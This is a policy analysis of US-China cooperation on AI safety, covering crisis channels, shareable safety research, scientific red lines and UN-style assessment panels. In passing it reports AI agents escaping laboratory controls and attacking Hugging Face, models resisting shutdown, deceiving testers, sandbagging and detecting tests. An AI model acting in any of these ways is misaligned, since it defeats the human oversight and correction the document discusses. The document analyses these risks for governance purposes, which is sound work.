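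The record of crisis communication between the United States and China is discouraging. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. American diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take their calls. In 2008 the two armed forces agreed to set up a telephone link. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

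In 2001 Chinese officials probably did not want to speak before their leaders had settled on a position, and in 2023 Beijing treated talking as something the Americans had to earn, so a better phone line would not have helped in either case. An AI channel would face the same difficulty, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage in the hours leaders need to decide on a position. The two governments could reduce the problem by giving duty officers standing permission to confirm receipt of messages and exchange technical details, such as addresses to block. They could also rehearse every few months to make answering routine.

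### False warnings and exposed weaknesses

A government could abuse the channel by attacking deliberately and then blaming a runaway agent, which the victim would find hard to disprove in the first hours. The recipient should therefore not give a warning too much weight, and an agreement should leave it free to defend its networks regardless of the warning. But lying would carry some risk, because the victim could check the warning's details against its own records, and a government caught lying could not expect anyone to believe its next warning, even if it were true.

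Honest mistakes would be more common. A company may misread its logs, or report an intrusion that turns out to be the work of an ordinary criminal. Messages could state how confident the sender is and promise an update by a fixed time, as weather services do with storm forecasts. After too many false alarms, each side would start to ignore the other's messages, which is another reason to keep routine notices away from senior officials.

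The objection about weaknesses is harder to answer. A rival that is warned that an agent has used an unknown software flaw learns that the flaw exists and perhaps how to exploit it. It also learns what the sender's models can do and how badly a laboratory controlled one of them. If the recipient confirms that an attack has shut down a hospital or power company, it reveals how fragile that institution was. According to VOA, Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

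In the hospital case, the sender could disclose the affected network and the addresses immediately and withhold the method of entry until companies had fixed the flaw. The drawback is that the hospital might recover more slowly. Secrecy also benefits the sender less once an incident has crossed the border, because the victim already knows that something is wrong and will have to guess at the cause if it isn't told.

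The channel would be least useful for an incident that has not yet spread beyond the country where it began. If an AI agent escaped a laboratory's controls but had not yet done damage abroad, the government could say nothing and hope to contain it, as Schaefer expects Beijing to do. American officials, who often describe AI as a race with China, would also be tempted to keep quiet. An agreement could require early notice, but the other side would find it very hard to detect a violation.

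Political expectations are low as well. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He still sees value in dialogue as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

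The two governments could start with past incidents. Experts told VOA that even a first exchange of information about recent incidents would show that both sides are serious about keeping the channel open. The Hugging Face attack would be a sensible first case because OpenAI and outside investigators have already published much of what happened. American and Chinese engineers could work out when each side would have sent a warning and what information they would have included.

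## On what can rivals cooperate without strengthening each other?

The United States and China can cooperate most safely on shared procedures and on ways of checking each other's claims about AI. Joint work on testing models, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in November 2026, is riskier. Even a review of a past incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would teach each country's engineers something about how the other builds and guards its models.

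### How safety research can help a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways joint safety research could harm a participating country.

Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere. For instance, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it both better behaved and more useful. The research could also help the weaker country catch up, through its results or through access to the other side's staff and computers. It could expose secrets that have little to do with AI. Researchers estimating how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's networks, for example, have to know where those networks are weak. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

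Bucknall and colleagues then judged how far each danger applies to four areas of research.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
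| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are best suited to cooperation because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The paper's examples include safety frameworks for developers, standards for protecting model weights and a common definition of an "AI incident", which the US-China incident channel still lacks. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own products.

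Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it confirms a claim without requiring the other side to discover anything new. For example, checking a company's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset does not require working out from scratch what data it used. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let foreign aircraft photograph countries' territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution everyone had agreed in advance. Some risk remains, because an inspector in a data centre might notice how its security works, and a country that helped to build a checking tool might leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

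Evaluations are harder to share. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to draw out its full abilities, and the techniques they use may also make it more capable. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons contain specialist knowledge that no government wants to spread, and a rival can use a demanding test of hacking ability as a target for its own models.

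These ratings are specialists' judgements, and there is little experience to check them against. They also leave out benefits. Protocols look safe partly because they contain little that is new, so the safest area may not be the most useful. The paper's best precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States, which was ahead, shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. A technique that reliably stopped AI systems from copying themselves might meet the same two conditions.

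### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Discussions of a safe topic can still be unproductive if the two governments worry about different things. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. The documents included regulations, technical standards and company papers, but not international declarations, because the study focused on how each country sets its priorities at home. Researchers who read both languages went through the texts line by line, extracted 430 passages and sorted them by risk and type of policy. Two of the researchers then separately judged whether the countries' positions overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

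They found strong overlap on reliability, on telling users how a system works, on using AI to improve safety, and on bringing companies, scholars and officials together. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits and registration of models. It was weak on privacy, legal liability, disclosure, and limits on inputs such as computing power.

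China and the United States agree most on ordinary product quality, which matters less for frontier risk. On dangerous capabilities, they used similar words for different things. American officials asked how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Chinese practice has since moved closer to the American approach, most clearly in the tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory published in 2025.

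The American half of the comparison is now dated. Of 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked. But Siddiqui and colleagues' first recommendation was that the two governments discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from non-state actors. Bessent has since raised both topics, so the common interest seems to have outlasted the order.

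Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of both papers, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the best-known unofficial dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists. Neither paper is therefore disinterested, though that doesn't make the findings wrong. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that dialogue wouldn't necessarily do the most good in areas of common ground.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists have found it easier than governments to agree on what to study. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, and after several rounds of comments they produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

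A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. This makes it one of the clearest public examples of American and Chinese companies working on the same safety text. CAICT and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part, but the list of contributors appears to include nobody from the US Commerce Department's testing centre.

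The new edition adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures, because recent incidents showed that prevention alone is not enough. It prioritises misuse in cyberattacks, open-weight models (which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier), and models that resist oversight or recognise when they are being tested. It also lists defining "clear, operationalizable red lines" as a research task, so specialists still regard the details as unsettled. A companion report compares how companies manage AI agents, including ways to interrupt an agent and trace its actions.

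Bengio and colleagues call research on managing AI's risks "often an area of mutual interest" and cite Bucknall's paper in support. In one place they go further, saying that agreeing on priorities and sharing many of the results has "little to no competitive cost". Bucknall and colleagues were more careful, and several of the Singapore priorities belong to the area they considered riskier to share, such as harder tests of hacking ability and studies of how much a model helps someone build a weapon. Two rivals could safely agree that such tests are needed, but writing the tests together would be riskier.

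### The unofficial dialogues and their red lines

The Ditchley Park meeting before the Bletchley summit was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened it with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed limits that no AI system should cross. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no system should:

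- be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance";
- "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence";
- give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
- be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it might cross one of the other lines.

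Three of the five lines set a strict standard by forbidding an ability even if the system never uses it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may well have crossed the line on cyberattacks, depending on how much damage counts as serious.

The signatories wanted governments to register powerful models and to make developers show that their systems would stay within the red lines. A country would lose access to world markets if an international audit found its rules inadequate. Later statements filled in parts of this scheme. In Venice in September 2024, participants called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for emergency agreements between states and for research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on evidence that models already deceive their developers, and proposed an international body to coordinate standards for the red lines.

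At the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, participants warned that within a year people with little technical skill could gain some of the hacking abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They asked governments to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat.

Company staff have taken part in these exchanges. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the head of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research as signatories in Beijing. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice with Zhipu's chief scientist, and again in Shanghai with a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. No signatory of the first four statements is listed as working for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A researcher's signature does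 not commit their employer, and the public record contains the statements but little of what company staff told each other.

### Did the ideas reach official texts?

No official text is known to have taken a provision from an IDAIS statement. There are several similarities, but most have another plausible explanation.

The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines when scientists presented them in Beijing, but they do not name the officials or describe anything that followed. A press report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* interpreted the officials' presence as "tacit official endorsement". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement, also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 Shanghai conference.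 Such meetings give scientists a chance to share ideas with officials, but any influence here is claimed rather than demonstrated.

The most convincing link is to Shanghai AI Laboratory. It helped to host the Shanghai dialogue, two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement, and its 2025 risk framework also sets red lines. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, belongs to the same circle. But the framework is voluntary, and Chinese officials had long used "red line" for limits in other fields, such as the minimum area of farmland.

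China's standards committee, TC260, is a less certain case. Its first safety framework warned of AI that copies itself, six months after the Beijing statement, and its third, in September 2026, described models that deceive their testers. But worries about self-copying machines are much older than either document, and the third framework attributes its examples to industry reports. TC260 addressed weapons before the scientists did. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a standard from February 2024, a month before the Beijing meeting, mentioned AI-made chemical or biological weapons, and that a later draft left this out.

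Xi's speech in July 2026 contained his first known mention of losing control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on it, whose contributors doubted that he meant what safety researchers mean. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. The Carnegie Endowment had observed a year earlier that safety ideas can spread between political systems but take different forms in each, and this may be an example.

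The chair's statement from the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where Xi spoke, warns that frontier AI may threaten critical infrastructure. The London signatories had recently given much the same warning, but so had everyone who was worried about Anthropic's Mythos. The firmest limit that Washington and Beijing have both put in writing is human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which is not among the five red lines.

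### Exchanging methods for testing models

In his speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He did not say which practices. By Bucknall's criteria, the exchange could be nearly harmless or fairly risky, depending on which ones the governments share.

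The governments could start by having their testers compare how long before release they receive a model, who outside the company examines it, and what happens if it fails. Comparing these protocols carries little risk, and both countries would gain if neither released a model carelessly. Next, they might agree on thresholds, for example that a model able to shut down a hospital network by itself needs strict safeguards before release, while each keeps its own tests secret. But neither could then tell whether the other's tests were any good. Bucknall and colleagues mention early versions of secure systems that let outsiders run an evaluation without revealing the test data, which might eventually help.

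Both sides also want to know when a model is deliberately underperforming. TC260 and the Singapore scientists each list this as a problem, and general research on the reliability of tests should reveal few secrets. Deciding which methods to share is difficult, however, because a method that reveals the full ability of an underperforming model may also improve the performance of a model that isn't holding back. The governments should not exchange the actual test questions on weapons and hacking or give each other access to unreleased models.

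The United States probably has more to lose from sharing techniques. In May, Bessent said the talks were possible because America was "in the lead" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). The argument for sharing anyway is the same as it was for permissive action links. Americans benefit if Chinese developers catch a dangerous fault before releasing a model, particularly if they publish the weights, which can't be recalled.

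### Intelligence gathering and delay

A rival might use such meetings to gather intelligence. A tester who explains why a question is in an exam also reveals which AI ability worries their government, and some Chinese participants in these dialogues work for state bodies. To reduce this risk, Bucknall and colleagues propose confining cooperation to topics where each side can take part without disclosing what the other lacks. They add that universities already ask researchers to check a partner's military links and sanctions status, though few of these checks address risks specific to AI.

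A ban on official talks would also stop only a small part of the contact between the two countries. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. Both sides learn from the contact. The Carnegie Endowment counts insight into China's approach among the benefits of engaging with its AI safety association, and a government that understands a rival's safeguards is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. These arguments are stronger for talks between officials than for talks between company scientists, who know unpublished techniques and may accidentally reveal something in casual conversation. Each government could reduce that risk by sending people who write and run tests instead of people who build models.

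Others suspect that talks are a way to gain time, a possibility Bill Drexel raised about China in 2023. So far, the dialogue has not restrained the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, and Washington announced further chip restrictions six days after Bessent's speech.

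The charge is more serious if it means that both governments could use the talks as an excuse not to regulate their own companies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments in September 2025 to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. By late November 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but had published no limit on model capabilities. A deadline for a joint product, such as a definition of an AI incident, would make it easier to tell whether the talks are achieving anything.

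## What could a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC do?

A scientific panel could give the United States and China a shared description of what frontier AI can do and how well anyone can control it, but it could not oblige either government to act. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel already do international work of this kind, and Chinese experts have contributed to both. Unlike the IPCC, neither lets governments approve its findings. The US government declined to support either in 2026.

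### How scientists and governments write an IPCC report

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Scientists volunteer their time to do this work, and member governments take part at every stage.

1. Governments settle the scope. Experts draft an outline of the report, chapter by chapter, and governments approve or amend it at a plenary session.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments have elected, chooses among the nominees and tries to balance disciplines and regions.
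3. The authors send a first draft to other experts, then a second draft to both experts and governments, and respond to the comments. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.
4. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Any government can object to a sentence, but the authors attend the session and can refuse a change that contradicts the full report.

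Governments also accept the full report, but they do not debate each line of it.

### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

A government that has argued over every sentence of a summary and then approved it can't easily disown the findings. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the report. Because they had already approved the summary, they objected to that word but largely didn't dispute the science.

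*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, argues that the process of reaching agreement is valuable in itself. Officials who negotiate a summary get to know the scientists and one another, and many of them work on the same subject in other forums.

Government approval makes the wording more cautious. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe human influence on the climate before settling on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, developing countries objected to figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, and governments removed them from a summary but left them in the full report. Pouget and colleagues note that critics accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach a compromise.

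Governments would have at least as much to argue about in a report on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose reports do not need governments' approval, wrote in its first report that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". China would probably have objected to that phrase. American officials might have struck out the report's reference to "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support", which comes close to describing export controls.

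Approval also binds only the governments that take part, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. At present, requiring line-by-line approval would bring an AI panel all the delay and caution of that process without committing the United States to anything.

Governments can probably make progress on problems such as climate change without the shared scientific understanding that Pouget and colleagues call a necessary precondition. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control over nuclear weapons without a panel. A panel should be most useful where governments disagree about the facts, and less useful where they agree on the danger but distrust each other.

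### A six-year cycle and the pace of AI

Pouget and colleagues estimate that an IPCC cycle typically takes five to seven years, and the latest complete one ran from 2015 to 2023. An AI panel that began a six-year cycle in late 2020 would be finishing now. Governments would have approved its report's outline when GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading language model, about two years before ChatGPT, and would have had little reason to plan a chapter on agents that break out of test environments.

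The UN Scientific Panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double 10 to 18 times over a six-year cycle. Even 10 doublings would take a model from tasks that take a programmer an hour to tasks that take about half a year. The trend may not last that long, but a panel could not assume at the start of a cycle that it would stop.

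Test scores have also risen quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

Even a report produced quickly soon goes out of date. When the panel published its findings on 1 July 2026, its clearest example of models disobeying safety instructions to avoid being shut down came from laboratory experiments. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face ten days later.

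A government could not wait six years to learn whether a new model can attack a power grid, but some questions about AI would still suit a slow assessment. The panel cites a study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. A Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Explaining the difference will take years of data from more countries, and a government could reasonably wait for a careful answer.

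### Three proposals for an AI panel

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an International Panel on AI Safety in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. They and five co-sponsors, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wanted an independent group of experts to report regularly to governments on what AI could do and how it was likely to develop. They modelled the panel on the IPCC but wanted scientists, not diplomats, to lead it. Three of the seven sponsors ran or had run technology companies. Their involvement might have helped the panel get information from the industry, but it would also have made the panel's independence harder to defend.

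Pouget and colleagues concluded in an August 2024 paper that no single body could do everything people wanted from "an IPCC for AI". Including more countries makes a report more legitimate but slows it down. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but leaves out the newest results, which companies often keep to themselves. A narrow focus on frontier risk would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the benefits of AI, which, according to the paper, include China and France.

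They proposed splitting the work into two reports. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, with governments closely involved, a cycle of several years and a broad remit covering benefits as well as risks. Independent scientists would write a second report at least once a year, solely on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The UN could then draw on the second report without having to approve it.

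Pouget and colleagues struggled to find a host for the annual report, partly because of China. The network of AI safety institutes had the right expertise but included only a few friendly countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which represents mostly wealthy countries, had long produced annual reports but was unlikely to accept China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was less politically contentious but had less reliable funding.

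The third proposal came from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of 39 experts, two of them from China. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel whose members would serve in a personal capacity. They would write an annual report, quarterly digests of research on how AI could help development, and extra reports on urgent subjects. Governments would discuss the results in a separate policy dialogue. Later that month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation in which they agreed to create both the panel and the dialogue.

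While diplomats were negotiating the panel's details, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise on the role of governments. An expert committee would write the annual report, and a council of 40 states could review it and add footnotes. A government could then record its disagreement without blocking or weakening a finding. This would have been a sensible way to include both China and the United States, but the General Assembly did not adopt it.

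### The International AI Safety Report

The report that Sunak announced at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts worked on each full edition.

Governments advise on the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* but do not approve it. The report lists an advisory panel of representatives from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Britain set the procedures and gave the chair full control of the text. Panel members can comment and dissent, as Ireland's representative did in 2024 because they found the interim version too negative in tone.

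China has taken part throughout. It nominated Yi Zeng, one of the Ditchley Park signatories, for the first edition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. China also backed the second edition. The United States had a nominee for the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The refusal probably reflects the Trump administration's dislike of international AI governance more than an objection to a particular finding, since the two editions make broadly similar arguments.

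The first edition divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole, such as job losses. It reported wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control was, without trying to settle it. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be unnecessary, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

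By the second edition, some of the evidence was firmer. In 2025 several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use, so a good result in a safety test was less reliable than before. Twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risk, but there was little evidence of how well the safeguards worked in practice.

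An annual report has proved too slow to cover some new AI results. After the authors finished writing the first edition, OpenAI announced much stronger test results for its model o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication. His team published two shorter updates in late 2025 instead of leaving new results until February.

The report's main weakness as a basis for diplomacy is that no government or international institution owns it. Britain provides the secretariat, but the report still lacks the permanent international host that Pouget and colleagues wanted. A government can praise the report without accepting any sentence in it, or ignore it, as the United States now largely does.

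### How the UN chose its Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel in August 2025. Assembly records show that no country, including the United States, asked for a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer, and UN staff can't join. The panel publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs on subjects of its choice, and may not prescribe policy.

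The Assembly limited the panel to civilian AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons or whether people keep control of military decisions. The panel's first report also leaves out chemical and biological misuse where armed forces are involved. The panel therefore cannot help Washington and Beijing define the "major military action" that Bessent mentioned after Shenzhen.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly approved the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Inquirer reported that European and Asian allies of the United States voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

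The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine objected more narrowly that the Russian member had a conflict of interest because of his links with state institutions, including a large state-owned bank. China supported the list and asked the panel to treat capacity-building, which mainly means help for developing countries, as a "core issue".

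The two Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Haitao Song, who leads an AI research institute in Shanghai. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, also serve, even though their government voted against the panel. Because members do not represent governments, the panel can keep American and Chinese scientists working together when official relations are bad, but its members cannot commit their governments to anything.

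Governments had disagreed about how much influence to keep over the panel. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. The bloc usually speaks at the UN as the Group of 77 and China, so China was closer to the side that wanted an IPCC-style role for governments.

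The richer countries largely won. The new UN Scientific Panel differs considerably from the IPCC, although critics and supporters were quick to call it an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). A plenary of governments sets the IPCC's rules and approves its summary, whereas the UN panel writes its own rules, and neither governments nor UN officials review its findings. Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN against a purely scientific process like this, fearing that it would dilute the material on AI risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

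But the advice looks less convincing than it did in 2024, now that the United States is opposed. If governments had controlled the text, the United States could have spent the first year contesting every paragraph, or stayed away and left China with more influence over the wording.

### The first UN report and the Geneva Dialogue

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and published its preliminary report on 1 July.

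The panel's central finding is that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also said that few countries can do much about this. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Institutions in the two countries produced all but 13 of the notable models of 2025.

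These warnings could matter in Beijing because of who endorsed them. China Daily could dismiss Amodei's call for a slowdown as self-serving, but it is harder to dismiss a similar warning from a UN body that China voted for and that has two Chinese members. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But Xinhua was reporting a press release, so the quotation shows only that the state news agency found the message acceptable. Members also agreed to the report as a whole, and the panel did not expect them all to endorse every point.

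Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the report was less independent than it should be. They objected that the panel had not published its members' interests or explained how it chose its topics. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. The researchers also thought it had smoothed over disagreements that it was supposed to record. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from someone hostile to the idea.

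The criticism about disagreement is the most important for US-China relations. The IPCC attaches terms such as "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90%, to its main findings. Similar terms could show readers in Washington and Beijing which claims about loss of control the panel considered well supported and which its members disagreed about. The panel had only a few months, which may excuse the omission from a preliminary report but not from the next one.

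The UN timed publication for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society, and it has no power to regulate. El Salvador and Estonia were its first co-chairs. The Assembly asked the co-chairs to write a summary of each session, so governments do not have to agree on a text.

In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke questioned whether the Dialogue and the many AI summits were becoming anything coherent. One advantage of the Dialogue over the summits is that every UN member can attend as of right, which China has long argued for. But its two days allow only an exchange of positions, and developing countries' wish for access to AI competes with frontier risk for time on the agenda.

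The next session, in New York in May 2027, should be more demanding. Its co-chairs will hold consultations to find "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, and the panel will present its next annual report. The Assembly may then reconsider the future of the panel and the Dialogue at its session beginning in September 2027, which would give the United States another chance to oppose them.

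| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five to seven years per cycle | A year or so, with shorter updates | One report a year, plus briefs; the first took about four months |
| Independence | Scientists write, but governments shape the summary | High, with the chair in control of the text; Britain provides the secretariat | High from governments; less clear from companies and donors |
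| Government ownership | High, because governments approve every line of the summary | Moderate, through nominees who advise; no US backing in 2026 | Low over the text, though the Assembly appoints the members; the US voted against |
| Access to company data | Rarely needed | Published material only | No right to demand it |

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's assessment are more alike than Pouget and colleagues intended. Independent experts write both, both appear about once a year, and Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel. The panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report for some of its main points about safety testing, so governments should not count the two as separate confirmation of the same finding. There is still no text that governments have approved. The panel and the Dialogue could produce a short one, perhaps a page of agreed findings each year,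 without submitting the full report to negotiation.

### Evidence that only the companies have

The IPCC could assess climate change without help from the oil companies. From the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists privately made accurate forecasts of global warming, but public researchers could measure temperatures and build climate models themselves. AI companies have much more control over the evidence about their products. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model and may not know it exists.

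The UN Scientific Panel accepts much of this objection. It found that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Safety therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill". Four of the panel's 40 members could know more because, according to Oweke, their main jobs are at large American technology companies. But some of those companies have been accused of suppressing unwelcome research by their own staff, and these members presumably could not reveal confidential results anyway.

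One reply is that a panel can learn a great deal from public evidence. Anyone can test open-weight models, companies publish long reports on new models, and independent groups such as METR run their own tests. Tucker and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They point out that the panel criticised developers for assessing themselves, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of their examples, the doubling time for software tasks, seems a little unfair because it comes from METR, not a company. But METR often needs a company's permission to test a model before release.

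Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies give their results to a trusted intermediary, which could combine them with other companies' data, remove names and commercial secrets, and pass the rest to a panel. Governments could require companies to report, and could protect those that report honestly from legal penalties. National AI safety institutes are obvious candidates for the intermediary role, and Britain's institute already tests some models before release. China's association does little testing, so the panel would have the least data on unreleased Chinese models.

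The objection is strongest against the idea that a panel can warn governments of new dangers. The UN describes its panel as an "early-warning system", but the Assembly gave it the job of analysing existing research, so the panel can't warn anyone about a result that a company has kept private. Even OpenAI was slow to learn of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, and a panel of part-time experts could not have found out sooner. Governments need their own reporting laws to learn of such dangers early.

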